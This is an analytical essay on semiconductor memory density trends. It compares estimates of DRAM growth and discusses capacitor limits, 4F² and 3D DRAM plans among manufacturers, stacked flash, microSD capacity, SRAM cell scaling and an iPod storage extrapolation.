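Ma and Patterson say that earlier fourfold gains in capacity took three to six years each, and that the latest took more than ten. In the table, the latest gain also took more than ten years, but growth slowed earlier. Between 2002 and 2014, capacity grew at a rate that would quadruple it in eight years. Dating the 1-gigabit chip to 2003, when manufacturers expected to produce it in volume, shortens this only to a little over seven years.

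The slow doubling in the late-1970s row is partly due to the date used for the 64-kilobit chip. Hitachi had its own on the market in 1980, according to the Institute of Electrical Engineers of Japan. Using that date shortens the doubling time from 30 months to 24.

Most of the growth in capacity between Hitachi's chip and a recent 16-gigabit Samsung chip came from higher density rather than a bigger die. Hitachi's die measured 25.8 square millimetres, so it stored about 2,500 bits per square millimetre. *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook* (Choe, 2025) reports that the Samsung die measured 36.7 square millimetres. Choe works for TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to find out how they are made. Capacity rose 262,144-fold between the two chips while the die became only 1.4 times as large, so density rose about 184,000-fold.

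Most of that came from finer lines. Hitachi used a 3-micrometre process, and Choe puts the smallest feature of the Samsung chip at 12.5 nanometres, which is 240 times smaller in width and 57,600 times smaller in area. The remaining factor of about 3.2 came from fitting more bits into the same number of features. What Moore called "cleverness" had accounted for a factor of 50 to 100 by 1975, so he was right that it was running out, at least for DRAM.

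### Three estimates of recent growth

Three recent estimates of how fast DRAM still improves appear to contradict one another. Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024) write in *The Memory Wall*, an article for the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, that "DRAM doesn't scale anymore" and that density only doubled in the last decade. Ma and Patterson's estimate of a fourfold increase in more than ten years is equivalent to less than 15% a year. Adrian (2025), in *Debunking Myths About DRAM Market Trends*, reports that the density of prototypes shown at ISSCC has grown steadily by 23% a year.

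| Estimate | Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Bit density | About 2014–2024 | 7% | 2 times |
| Ma and Patterson | Capacity per die | 2014 onwards | Under 15% | Under 4 times |
| Adrian | Bit density of prototypes | 1999–2023 | 23% | 8 times |

Adrian's figure needs some care, because his article summarises the charts of an earlier one without listing the chips behind them, and one of its growth rates is wrong. He says the largest capacity at the conference doubled in the eight years or so before 2023, and calls this an acceleration to an annual factor of 1.32. But doubling in eight years is an annual factor of 1.09, which is slower than the 1.11 he gives for the two decades before. His density figure is consistent, since tenfold growth in 11 years is 23% a year. The conference's own trends report, ISSCC (2023), charts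 density for flash but only bandwidth for DRAM, so its charts do not show whether his figures are right. It does describe a 24-gigabit DRAM die. Three times the 8 gigabits of 2014 would be growth of 13% a year, close to Ma and Patterson's rate.

Measurements of individual dies give a better check. Below about 20 nanometres, manufacturers stopped naming their processes by line width and called the generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c. Micron uses Greek letters for the last three, so its 1β is a 1b process and its 1γ a 1c process. Dies also come in several types: DDR for servers and personal computers, LPDDR for phones, and GDDR for graphics cards. These types use much the same memory cells but differ in the circuitry around them.

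The older measurements come from the semiconductor news site SemiWiki, which covered an earlier talk by Choe. The newest come from *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026), another SemiAnalysis article.

| Die | Process | Gigabits per mm² | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, 8 gigabits | Late 2010s | Up to 0.167 | Product |
| Samsung | 1y | 0.237 | Product |
| Samsung LPDDR5X | 1a | 0.341 | Product |
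| SK hynix DDR5, 16 gigabits | 1b | 0.421 | Product |
| Micron LPDDR5, 16 gigabits | 1b | 0.435 | Product |
| Samsung LPDDR5X, 16 gigabits | 1b | 0.436 | Product |
| Samsung LPDDR6, 16 gigabits | Probably 1b | 0.360 | Conference chip |
| SK hynix GDDR7 | 1c | 0.412 | Conference chip |
| SK hynix LPDDR6 | 1c | 0.59 | Estimate by Ahmad and colleagues |

The three product figures for 1b are capacity divided by die area. Choe's own figures are 0.447 for Samsung, 0.431 for SK hynix and 0.435 for Micron, but Choe counts 1,024 megabits to the gigabit for the first two and 1,000 for the third. Micron and Samsung are level when both are counted the same way.

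By these measurements, an estimate of only a twofold density increase in a decade is too low. The density of Micron's dies rose from 0.167 to 0.435, a factor of 2.6, in the five or six years before its 1b chip appeared in phones in 2023. That is growth of 17 to 21% a year, or a doubling every three and a half to four and a half years. This compares only two chips from one manufacturer, and the starting date is approximate, but the result is much closer to Adrian's figure than to that of Patel and colleagues.

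### Where the gap between the estimates comes from

Capacity per chip understates the growth in density, in large part because manufacturers used some of the extra density to make dies smaller. An 8-gigabit die at 0.167 gigabits per square millimetre covers 48 square millimetres, while Micron's 16-gigabit die covers 37. Density rose 2.6-fold, but Micron only doubled the capacity and used the rest of the gain to make the die 23% smaller, which yields more dies from each wafer.

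The most common die has grown even less than the largest. Patel and colleagues point out that 16-gigabit dies had been available in volume for eight years by 2024 and were still the most common. Manufacturers keep making them with newer processes. TechInsights' *Quick Look at SK hynix D1c DRAM Node* (2026) describes a 16-gigabit DDR5 die from the new 1c generation. When Patel and colleagues wrote that density had doubled, they probably meant the capacity of the most common die. For the boom years, they give the same 18-month doubling time for "memory bit density" in one passage and for capacity per chip in another. A move from 8 to 16 gigabits as the standard die would also be exactly a doubling.

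If prototypes always precede products by two years, plotting prototypes instead of products moves the density curve two years to the left but doesn't change its slope. The slope changes when the delay varies or when companies choose to show different kinds of chip. For example, the GDDR7 chips presented at conferences in 2024, 2025 and 2026 had densities of 0.192, 0.309 and 0.412 gigabits per square millimetre, which is growth of 46% a year by conference date. But Samsung made the first chip with its old 1z process and the second with 1b, and the third was SK hynix's first on 1c. The industry took much longer than two years to make the three process steps from 1z to 1c.

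Comparisons between chip types are just as risky. GDDR7 normally has about 70% of the density of LPDDR5X because its faster connections need a larger periphery. Ahmad and colleagues used relative densities like this to estimate that SK hynix's 1c LPDDR6 will reach 0.59, which may be too high. Samsung's LPDDR6 chip, the only one with a published area, is almost 20% less dense than the company's older LPDDR5X on what is probably the same process. LPDDR6 divides each die into two sections with separate control circuits, which takes up about 5% of the area, and Ahmad and colleagues suspect that Samsung's chip has other problems.

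The starting year accounts for some of the rest. At 23% a year, density grows about 150-fold between 1999 and 2023. Growth of 27% a year until 2014 and 18% a year afterwards would give about the same total. Adrian's average is therefore compatible with the slower recent growth that the Micron dies suggest.

Adrian shows that DRAM line width kept shrinking after about 2010. Many people thought it had stopped because charts with a linear scale fall steeply until then and look nearly flat afterwards. On a logarithmic scale, the same data show line width halving about every seven years throughout, compared with every six years before 1998. Finer lines alone therefore raised density by about 22% a year.

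Yet even the highest of the three estimates, 23% a year, is far below the old rate of doubling every 18 months, which requires 59% a year. At 23%, density takes more than three years to double, so DRAM has kept improving exponentially, but more slowly than any of the usual versions of Moore's law predict.

### How a DRAM cell stores and returns a bit

The slowdown has a physical cause, mainly in the capacitor. A DRAM die arranges its cells in a grid. A wire called a wordline runs along each row and switches that row's transistors on or off. Another, called a bitline, runs along each column and carries charge into and out of the capacitors. To write a bit, the chip switches on the transistor and charges or empties the capacitor. To read it, the chip switches on the transistor and measures the charge that comes out.

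Very little comes out. By Patel and colleagues' figures, a modern capacitor has a capacitance of 6 to 7 femtofarads (a femtofarad is a millionth of a billionth of a farad) and holds about 40,000 electrons when full, which implies a voltage of about 1 volt. The bitline serves many other cells, so it has a much larger capacitance, more than 30 femtofarads. When the transistor opens, the charge spreads over both, and the bitline's voltage changes by

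ΔV = (V_cell − V_bitline) × C_cell / (C_cell + C_bitline).

Suppose the bitline starts at 0.5 volts, halfway between the voltages for 0 and 1. A full cell of 6.5 femtofarads then raises it by 0.5 × 6.5 / 36.5, or about 0.09 volts, and an empty cell lowers it by the same amount. The chip has to distinguish the two reliably, billions of times a second, on bitlines only a few dozen nanometres apart.

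Leakage makes this harder. If a full cell loses a quarter of its electrons, its voltage drops by a quarter and the signal on the bitline halves. The chip rewrites each cell as often as every 32 milliseconds. To lose no more than a quarter of its charge in that time, a cell must leak less than a twentieth of a trillionth of an ampere. Rewriting more often would help, but rewriting already uses 10% or more of a DRAM chip's power.

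A sense amplifier at the end of each bitline detects the signal by comparing the bitline with an idle neighbour that started at the same voltage. It then drives the two voltages apart until one reads clearly as 1 and the other as 0. This also restores the charge that the read drained from the cell.

Dennard's one-transistor cell, invented in 1967, needed a better sense amplifier before the industry could use it. Its signal was too weak for the circuits of the time, so Intel's early DRAM used three transistors per cell. Karl Stein at Siemens developed a modern sense amplifier in 1971, but Siemens had no use for it and moved him to other work. Robert Proebsting at the American company Mostek later had the same idea independently, and by 1977 Mostek's 16-kilobit chip, which combined the amplifier with Dennard's cell, led the market. DRAM has kept this basic design ever since.

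### Why smaller cells are harder to read

A processor's transistors need less charge as they shrink, and until the mid-2000s that made them faster. A DRAM capacitor has to keep nearly the same charge in a smaller space, because the sense amplifier still needs a signal it can read. For an insulating layer wrapped around a cylinder, capacitance is roughly proportional to

κ × π × D × h / t,

where D is the cylinder's diameter, h its height, t the thickness of the insulator and κ the insulator's dielectric constant, a measure of how much charge it helps the capacitor to hold. Smaller cells force D down, so manufacturers have to make up for it with one of the other three quantities.

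Manufacturers have mostly made the cylinders taller. Capacitors are now about 1,000 nanometres high and a few tens of nanometres wide. Patel and colleagues put the ratio of height to width at close to 100, while Micron gives about 40, which better fits the space in the cells Choe measured. Manufacturers have to etch billions of deep, narrow holes on a wafer without letting any lean into the next, then coat the inside of each with several flawless layers a few nanometres thick. Deeper holes also need a thicker etching mask, which is harder to pattern finely.

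A thinner insulator would also raise the capacitance, but it leaks more. Choe's *DRAM Scaling Trend and Beyond* gives a thickness of only 6 or 7 nanometres, with capacitance already below 10 femtofarads in the 1z and 1a generations. Choe expected that capacitance might fall to 5 or 6 femtofarads by 1c, although manufacturers wanted to keep it above 6 or 7. The remaining option is to raise the insulator's dielectric constant. Choe thinks further shrinking will require materials with a constant above 50 and names strontium titanate, with ruthenium electrodes, as a candidate.

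Each sense amplifier has to fit the spacing of the bitlines, and as it gets smaller, random differences between its transistors matter more. Smaller capacitors also give it a weaker signal. Designers can strengthen the signal by shortening the bitlines, which reduces the capacitance of each one, but shorter bitlines need more amplifiers, and these take up area that could hold cells.

These problems have slowed the shrinking from one generation to the next. Choe reports that for many years Micron reduced its line width to between 75% and 85% of the previous generation's. With 1z the figure was 92%, and for Samsung and SK hynix it was more than 92%. Because a cell's area scales with the square of the line width, shrinking the line width to 80% fits 56% more cells in the same area, while shrinking it to 92% fits only 18% more.

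Density has still risen faster than one would expect from these numbers. TechInsights measured Micron's 1b die as 42% denser than its 1a predecessor (*Discover the Inaugural Analysis Reports on D1β DRAM*). Micron's own figure is 35%, as reported in IEEE Spectrum's *DRAM's Moore's Law Is Still Going Strong* (2022). Samsung gained 31% between the same two generations. In *Materials Enabled Memory Scaling and New Architectures*, Chen, Fishburn and colleagues (2023) attribute the last decade's progress more to materials that allow taller, narrower structures and more uniform features than to new cell designs. They work for Applied Materials, which sells the equipment for depositing those materials, but the evidence on capacitors is consistent with their account.

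### What 4F² can add

Engineers describe the size of a memory cell in units of F², where F is the smallest line width the process can make. This separates the two ways of fitting more cells into an area: making F smaller, or using fewer F² per cell. DRAM cells took up 8F² until 2007 and have taken up 6F² since then. The next step would be 4F².

Four is the minimum for a flat grid with one cell at each crossing. A line needs a width of F and a gap of F before the next line, so wordlines can be no closer than 2F from one to the next, and the same is true of bitlines. The smallest cell is therefore 2F × 2F, or 4F². Compared with 6F², the saving in area is

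1 − 4/6 = 1/3,

and the number of cells that fit into the same space rises by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5. (Patel and colleagues give the theoretical gain as 30%, apparently because they treat the reduction in area as if it were the increase in density.) Manufacturers can make this gain only once. At the pace of the boom years, DRAM would have achieved as much in under eleven months, and at 23% a year it would take about two years.

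Cells cover only part of a complete die, so the gain there could be much smaller. Choe measured the area of Samsung's 1b cell at 0.00123 square micrometres. About 17 billion such cells take up about 21 of the die's 36.7 square millimetres, or 57%. Reducing each cell's area by a third and changing nothing else would shrink the die by 7 square millimetres and raise density by 24%, about half the theoretical gain.

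Labels such as 6F² are also idealised. A 6F² cell should measure 2F by 3F. In Samsung's chip the bitlines are 37.6 nanometres apart, which is three times Choe's F of 12.5 nanometres, but the wordlines are 32.6 nanometres apart, or 2.6F. The real cell therefore covers about 7.8F², and the cells of SK hynix, Micron and the Chinese manufacturer CXMT cover nearly the same multiple of F². A cell labelled 4F² could likewise cover more than 4F².

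The transistor has to stand upright for the cell to fit into 4F². In today's cells, current flows sideways through the transistor, which takes up room. A vertical channel transistor puts the bitline at the bottom, the channel above it with the gate around it, and the capacitor on top, so the whole cell occupies one column. But stray charge can't drain from a channel that is isolated from the silicon below, so it builds up and makes the transistor leak. Ahmad and colleagues report that this effect shortens the time that Samsung's 16-gigabit test chip, presented at ISSCC in 2026, keeps its data.

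Samsung's chip also has the sense amplifiers and other core circuits underneath the cells. Samsung makes the cells and the circuits on separate wafers, then bonds them together. DRAM needs far more connections between the wafers than flash does, so the engineers regrouped the wordline drivers and cut the number of signals for them by 75%. The share of area that the core circuits occupy outside the cell array fell from 17% to 2.7%. Samsung gave no density for the chip. If its 1b die made the same saving and also had cells a third smaller, the die would shrink to about 24 square millimetres and density would rise by roughly half. Much of the new design's benefit may therefore come from wafer bonding, and the rest from the smaller cell.

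### Why manufacturers disagree about 4F²

By late 2026 the four largest DRAM manufacturers had different plans, even though they faced the same physics. CXMT is moving first. Nam (2026) reports in *CXMT's new DRAM tech to test Korean memory makers' dominance* that the company's president said in October it would launch server memory with 4F² cells by the end of the year. Memory makers' shares fell over the next two trading days, with SK hynix down 10%. EconoTimes' *Samsung and CXMT Advance 4F² DRAM as Micron Develops 3D Options* describes the plan more modestly, as a plan to supply samples, and Nam quotes an industry official who wants to see yields and customers before drawing conclusions.

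CXMT probably turned to the 4F² layout because US-led export restrictions keep it from buying machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest lines. Without those machines, it has more to gain from a better layout than from a smaller F. Patel and colleagues had drawn that inference from an 18-nanometre 4F² chip that CXMT demonstrated in late 2023. CXMT's rivals could still shrink their existing cells and did not need to change the design.

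The move would bring CXMT close to its rivals but not ahead of them. Choe measured the cell in its recent 16-nanometre process at 0.0020 square micrometres. Reducing that by a third gives 0.00133, the size of Micron's 1b cell, which has a 6F² layout and was on the market in 2023. Even if the whole die shrank by a third, density would reach only about 0.36 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with at least 0.42 for the three larger makers' 1b dies. CXMT could increase density further by also reducing F, but Nam reports doubts about how far it can.

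Samsung and SK hynix intend to use 4F² when line widths drop below 10 nanometres. Press reports in April claimed that Samsung had found a working die in 10a, the first process of that class. Observers expect production around 2028, although Samsung has not announced a date. SK hynix showed a 4F² platform on its roadmap in 2025, also without a date for mass production. It is still publishing research on the design, including a paper listed in *2026 IEEE Symposium on VLSI Technology Images and Captions* on a version with shielded bitlines and a second gate behind each transistor. Both companies can wait because they can still shrink 6F² cells a little further, though Choe thinks 10 nanometres may be the last step for that design.

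Micron has rejected 4F² DRAM after working on it for two decades. It concluded that the design offers no meaningful density advantage, costs more and is harder to make, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron pulls the plug on future 4F² DRAM after two decades*. DIGITIMES's *Micron dismisses 4F-squared DRAM as CXMT presses ahead* (2026) gives the difficulty of shrinking the capacitor as the technical reason. Micron will keep 6F² and then move to 3D DRAM.

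A rough calculation supports Micron's point about the capacitor. A vertical transistor takes up less area, but the capacitor above it also has to fit into the smaller cell. Cutting the cell's area by a third reduces the capacitor's diameter by about 18%, and its capacitance falls by the same proportion if the height and insulator stay the same. A 6.5-femtofarad capacitor would drop to 5.3 femtofarads, below the level that manufacturers want to keep. To restore the charge, Micron would have to make the cylinder 22% taller, when it is already about 40 times as tall as it is wide.

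Samsung's design partly answers Micron's objection. It puts the sense amplifiers under the cells, so shorter bitlines take up little extra area, and a shorter bitline needs less charge from the capacitor. But a manufacturer can put circuits on a second wafer without using 4F² cells. Micron plans to bond wafers for its next DRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron plans to use wafer bonding and High-NA EUV for next-gen DRAM*. It might get much of the same saving while keeping the larger cell. The outcome depends on yields and costs that no manufacturer has published. Micron's objection is strongest for a company that can still reduce F. CXMT may not be able to, so an expensive 4F² cell could be the better option for it.

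Neither choice would bring back the old growth rate. Shrinking from Samsung's 12.5 nanometres to 10, which Choe regards as the likely limit of 6F², would fit 56% more cells in the same area, and changing to 4F² would add at most another 50%. Together they would multiply the number of cells per area by 2.3, a little more than one doubling from the industry's 2023 level. The 1c generation has already delivered part of that gain.

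### Stacking cells in 3D DRAM

Further growth would require several layers of cells on one die. Flash manufacturers made this change years ago. In 3D DRAM, density would depend on the number of layers, and F could stay constant or increase. Samsung's roadmap also labels vertical-transistor cells "3D", but those have only one layer of capacitors, so the 4F² limit still applies to them.

The capacitor is again the main obstacle. It can't stand 1,000 nanometres tall in every layer, so it has to lie on its side, where its length takes up area. At that length, in a strip 38 nanometres wide, it covers about 31 times the area of Samsung's present cell. By this rough estimate, a manufacturer would need more than 30 layers just to match the density of an ordinary die, and each layer adds cost.

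Researchers are therefore looking for cells that need a smaller capacitor or none at all. Choe describes a cell with two transistors and no capacitor, made with indium gallium zinc oxide, for around 2028 or later. Oxide semiconductors of this kind leak far less than silicon, so a cell can keep its bit with less charge. Kioxia (2025), a Japanese flash maker, presented stackable transistors with oxide channels in December 2025 and said they would make 3D DRAM practical. So far these are laboratory results. The Asia Business Daily's *[Chip Talk] "Expanding Sub-10nm DRAM Capacity to 100Gb" Samsung's AI Memory Gambit* reported that in 2023 Samsung was already aiming for 100-gigabit dies with a 3D structure below 10 nanometres, which would hold about three times as much as the largest die of 2026. By March 2026, DIGITIMES's *DRAM scaling hits limits as next-generation memory faces delays* had reported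 delays to both 4F² and 3D DRAM.

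## Flash, on-chip memory and pocket devices: trends that continued, stalled or lost their buyers

Memory density grows at different rates for different kinds of memory, because each faces a different obstacle. In 2026 a square millimetre of a new flash chip holds up to 38 gigabits, compared with about 0.44 for DRAM and 0.04 for the SRAM inside processors. Flash density still doubles about every three years, while SRAM has hardly improved since 2020. The storage in a phone or music player also depends on what buyers want, so it follows a different trend.

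### Hwang's law

Flash chip capacity once grew faster than DRAM capacity ever did. Hwang Chang-gyu, who ran Samsung's semiconductor business, forecast in the early 2000s that flash chips would double in capacity every year, a rule soon known as Hwang's law. In *Industry's First 60-Nanometer 8-Gigabit NAND Flash Memory* (2004), he listed yearly doublings from 256 megabits in 1999 to 8 gigabits in 2004. Samsung announced 16 gigabits in 2005 and 32 in 2006. *Samsung Unveils World's First 64-Gigabit Flash Memory Chip* (Kim, 2007) reported the eighth doubling in eight years.

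Capacity rose eightfold from the 2004 chip to the 2007 chip. Line width fell from 60 nanometres to 30, which fits four times as many cells into the same area. The remaining doubling must have come from larger dies or more bits per cell, and manufacturers cannot repeat either of those changes every few years.

Hwang extended his forecast to 2012. Gray and Fitzgerald, in *Flash Disk Opportunity for Server Applications*, calculated that this meant 64 times the capacity of a 32-gigabit chip, or 2 terabits. They found it "hard to credit", but because Hwang had been right so far, they advised readers to prepare for terabyte flash drives. Gray's 2006 slides, *Tape is Dead Disk is Tape Flash is Disk*, give Samsung's prediction for 2012 as 1 terabit and trace the yearly doubling back to a 16-megabit chip in 1995.

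| Capacity per die | Year | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 16 megabits | 1995 | – |
| 256 megabits | 1999 | 12 months |
| 64 gigabits | 2007 | 12 months |
| 128 gigabits | 2013 | 6 years |
| 2 terabits | 2025 | 3 years |

Samsung's first chip with stacked cells held 128 gigabits, according to Engadget's *Samsung ships first 3D vertical NAND flash, defies memory scaling limits* (2013). Under Hwang's law, a chip of that year would have held 4 terabits, 32 times as much. SK hynix put a 2-terabit die into mass production in August 2025 (TrendForce, 2025), 13 years later than Hwang's law implied.

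The six-year gap in the table is somewhat too long because Hwang gives announcement dates. Samsung did not plan to mass-produce the 64-gigabit chip until the second half of 2009. Between production dates, the doubling took about four years. The last row agrees with Ma and Patterson, who say flash capacity continues to double every three years. That is growth of 26% a year, roughly twice the recent rate for DRAM dies.

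### From shrinking cells to stacking them

In flat flash, strings of cells lie side by side across the silicon. Smaller cells interfere more with their neighbours and fail more often. SemiWiki puts the practical limit near 16 nanometres, where the cost of printing the fine lines was also rising fast. Samsung reached 14 nanometres, but TechInsights (2019) lists the resulting chip at 128 gigabits, no more than the first stacked chip.

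Experts saw the limit coming and disagreed about what would follow. According to a January 2010 conference report published by Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, Micron's speaker said the industry would stack cells only if this proved practical. His personal pick to replace flash was phase-change memory, which stores bits by altering the structure of a material. Manufacturers turned to stacking instead. Samsung's first stacked chip had 24 layers, and DIGITIMES reported in February 2026 that the company was closing its last production line for flat flash.

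In stacked flash, the strings of cells run vertically. The manufacturer builds up layers, etches narrow holes through the whole stack and coats each hole with the films that trap charge and carry current. A cell forms wherever a hole crosses a conducting layer. Because each hole forms hundreds of cells, a stacked chip can hold more bits than a flat one even if its holes are much wider than a flat cell.

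A chip described in Kioxia's *Development of a 10th Generation 2Tb 4b/cell BiCS FLASH™ product* (2026) shows how much wider. It has 332 layers, stores four bits per cell and reaches 37.6 gigabits per square millimetre. The number of holes per square millimetre is therefore

37.6 billion / (332 × 4) ≈ 28 million,

or one for every 0.035 square micrometres, averaged over the die. A flat cell of the minimum size, 4F², would cover about 0.001 square micrometres at 16 nanometres. Each hole takes up about 35 times as much room but contains 332 cells, so the chip fits nearly ten times as many cells into the same area. DRAM makers cannot easily copy this because of their capacitors.

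Storing more bits per cell helps less each time. A cell with n bits needs 2^n levels of charge, and adding one more bit raises capacity by a fraction 1/n:

| Bits per cell | Levels of charge | Gain over one bit fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | – |
| 2 | 4 | 100% |
| 3 | 8 | 50% |
| 4 | 16 | 33% |
| 5 | 32 | 25% |

Kioxia's four-bit die is 30% denser than its three-bit die with the same 332 layers, which is close to the theoretical gain from the fourth bit. Kioxia's *Development of a 1Tb 3b/Cell BiCS FLASH™ generation10 product* (2025) gives the three-bit die's density as 29 gigabits per square millimetre. Writing four bits per cell is slower because the chip makes two checks for every level, and sixteen levels need more checks than eight. The first check is whether a cell's charge is close to its target, and the second is whether it has reached it. Kioxia's engineers overlapped the two checks,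 which made writing 4.2% faster.

### How fast flash density grows now

Three-bit dies from Kioxia and its manufacturing partner form a fairly consistent series. The figures up to 2021 come from AnandTech (2021). *Samsung to reveal 500-plus-layer NAND with 1.5Tb per die in February* (Downing, 2026) describes the Samsung chip in the last row, which is due at ISSCC in February 2027. The last two die areas were calculated by dividing capacity by density.

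| Maker | Presented | Layers | Capacity per die | Gigabits per mm² | Die area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kioxia | 2018 | 96 | 512 gigabits | 5.95 | 86 mm² |
| Kioxia | 2019 | 128 | 512 gigabits | 7.8 | 66 mm² |
| Kioxia | 2021 | Over 170 | 1 terabit | 10.4 | 98 mm² |
| Kioxia | 2025 | 332 | 1 terabit | 29 | 35 mm² |
| Samsung | 2027 | Over 500 | 1.5 terabits | 42 | 37 mm² |

Between 2018 and 2025, the density of Kioxia's flash memory rose 4.9-fold, doubling every 3.1 years. Capacity per die only doubled over the same period, because Kioxia used most of the gain to make the die smaller. Measuring this series by bits per chip would therefore make flash progress seem to have nearly stalled.

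Samsung's record goes back further, to 2015. CIO's *Flash memory's density surpasses hard drives for first time* (2016) reports that the company's stacked flash had reached 1.19 terabits per square inch that year, or 1.84 gigabits per square millimetre. The chip planned for 2027 would be 23 times as dense, which means a doubling every 2.7 years over the 12 years. Both series fit the three-year figure well, and neither shows a slowdown so far.

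Nearly all of this growth now comes from adding layers. Kioxia's layer count rose 3.5-fold between 2018 and 2025, which leaves a factor of 1.4 for everything else. Wafer bonding is another source of growth, and Kioxia (2026) uses it for its flash much as Samsung does in its test DRAM. By the same calculation as above, Samsung's planned chip has no more holes per square millimetre than Kioxia's, so its advantage comes entirely from being taller.

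Adding layers is hard because deeper holes are difficult to keep uniform and each layer requires more processing. Samsung builds its 400-layer generation as three separate stacks and connects them vertically (Kwon, *삼성전자, 400단 넘은 10세대 V낸드 공개*, 2026). High-volume chips still have around 300 layers. TechInsights' *Memory Technology Roadmaps* (2026) lists 286 for Samsung and 276 for Micron, with Kioxia moving to 332.

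### The fingernail-sized memory card

The microSD card has measured 11 by 15 by 1 millimetres since SanDisk introduced the format in 2004. SanDisk's early cards held up to 128 megabytes. The company released a 128-gigabyte card in 2014, and Kioxia began mass-producing 2-terabyte cards at the end of 2023.

| Period | Largest card at start and end | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2014 | 128 megabytes to 128 gigabytes | 10 | 12 months |
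| 2014–2023 | 128 gigabytes to 2 terabytes | 4 | About 2.5 years |

The first half exactly matches the pace of Hwang's law, several years after the law had failed, because card makers had learned to grind dies very thin and stack them. A 128-megabyte card needs only one 1-gigabit die, while the 2014 card contained sixteen 64-gigabit dies. If the early card did hold a single die, stacking supplied four of the ten doublings, and the capacity of each die doubled six times in ten years, or once every 20 months.

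Samsung had described the same combination in 2007, when it told Kim that sixteen of its new 64-gigabit chips could make a 128-gigabyte card. A fingernail-sized card with that capacity came out almost seven years later.

Kioxia's 2-terabyte card also has sixteen dies, so all the growth in the second half came from greater capacity per die. Sixteen of the newer 2-terabit dies would make a 4-terabyte card. If such a card came out in 2026, capacity would have doubled five times since the 2014 card, or once every 2.4 years. If yearly doubling had continued, the largest card of 2026 would hold 512 terabytes.

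### Why SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking

SRAM shares a die with the processor's logic and cannot use the methods that kept flash density growing. Each SRAM cell has six transistors. Four of them form a loop of two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The loop has two stable states, so it can store one bit. The other two transistors connect the cell to a pair of bitlines for reading and writing.

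These transistors have to be balanced against one another. The inverters must be strong enough to keep their state when the charge on the bitlines disturbs them during a read, but weak enough for the bitlines to overpower them during a write. Dayo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Memory*, identify the matching of the two inverters as the main limit. Near atomic dimensions, small manufacturing differences make one inverter stronger than the other and reduce the margin for error. Ordinary logic suffers less because every stage restores the signal before passing it on.

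A standard rule of circuit design shows why this gets worse. Random variation in a transistor's switching voltage is roughly proportional to

1 / √(W × L),

where W and L are the width and length of its gate. Halving the gate's area therefore increases the variation by 41%. Suppose a cell fails when the mismatch exceeds six standard deviations. In a 64-megabyte cache, which has about 537 million cells, a normal distribution predicts on average half a bad cell. With 41% more variation, the same mismatch is only 4.2 standard deviations, and about 6,000 cells fail. Designers can add spare cells and supporting circuits, but these take up area too.

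Dayo and colleagues conclude that "we can no longer make smaller SRAM cells." Li, Abdurraman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memory Specialization*, write more cautiously that cells have not shrunk significantly since the 7-nanometre process. The two papers share several authors, so their findings are not independent. These claims can be checked against cell areas from TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer of processors. The 2-nanometre figure comes from press reports of a TSMC conference paper in late 2024.

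| TSMC process | Start of volume production | Cell area (µm²) | Cells per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nanometres | 2018 | 0.027 | 37 million |
| 5 nanometres | 2020 | 0.021 | 48 million |
| 3 nanometres, first version | 2022 | 0.0199 | 50 million |
| 3 nanometres, second version | 2023 | 0.021 | 48 million |
| 2 nanometres | 2025 | About 0.0175 | 57 million |

The process names are not measurements of any part of the cell. The cell did not shrink between the 5-nanometre process and the second 3-nanometre version. If the 2-nanometre figure is right, cells can still get smaller, and the stronger claim is false. Even then, density would have risen 20% in about five years, and at that rate it would take 19 years to double.

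Even that may overstate the improvement. Intel's competing 18A process has a cell of 0.021 square micrometres, yet complete memory arrays on both processes hold about 38 megabits per square millimetre. Either the reported size of TSMC's cell is too low or the circuits around the cell take up the area it saves. Li and colleagues' version of the claim fits the data well. If each generation had still halved the area of a circuit, as it once did, the three generations after 7 nanometres would have shrunk TSMC's cell to 0.0034 square micrometres, a fifth of the size now reported.

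Ma and Patterson describe how Cerebras and Groq, two makers of AI processors, relied on SRAM alone, filling very large chips with it to avoid the slower connection to DRAM. Language models soon outgrew the SRAM, and both companies had to add external DRAM. At 38 megabits per square millimetre, an 800-square-millimetre die containing only SRAM would hold less than 4 gigabytes.

Manufacturers can stack a second die of SRAM on top of a processor, as AMD does, but this adds silicon without fitting more bits into each square millimetre of it. Li and colleagues also point to gain cells, which store charge in ordinary transistors and fit two to three times as many bits into the same area as SRAM. Unlike SRAM, gain cells need their data rewritten regularly.

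### The iPod that should have held 160,000 gigabytes

Buyers care more about how much a device can store than about the density of any chip. Brooks (2017), a roboticist who once ran a large computing laboratory at MIT, used to show its sponsors how much storage an iPod offered for about $400. The capacity doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 gigabytes in 2007. He would then extend the series and ask what people would do with so much memory in their pockets.

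The 2007 iPod had 160 gigabytes of storage, and ten more doublings would have brought that to about 160,000 by 2017. The iPhone with the most storage that year had 256 gigabytes, only 1.6 times as much as the 2007 iPod, and cost more than $400. The iPod with the most storage had 128 gigabytes, less than the 2007 model.

The iPods in Brooks's series stored music on miniature hard disks, which record bits magnetically on a spinning plate, so the series doesn't measure progress in memory chips. It is also more regular than Apple's actual range, which in 2005 included a 60-gigabyte model for $399. When Apple moved its players and phones to flash, it gave up cheap capacity for devices that were thinner, sturdier and used less power, so part of the apparent collapse comes from the change of technology.

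Brooks gives three reasons why an exponential trend can fail:

1. It reaches a physical limit.
2. Demand becomes saturated, so nobody pays for further growth.
3. The process was never exponential in the first place.

Flat flash and SRAM both ran into physical limits. Brooks explains that digital chips could shrink for so long because a circuit only has to detect whether charge is present, which it can still do with half as many electrons, until very few are left. SRAM ran into trouble earlier than this explanation suggests because its cells also depend on matched transistors. A physical limit on one technique need not stop density from growing. Flash manufacturers found another way to raise density, and growth resumed at about a third of its former rate.

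Brooks presents the iPod as a case of saturated demand, and his argument is persuasive for music. By Samsung's 2004 estimate, 16 gigabytes held 4,000 songs of five minutes each. The 160-gigabyte iPod could play for 139 days without repeating a song, and few people owned that much music. The iPod extrapolated to 2017 would have played for 380 years.

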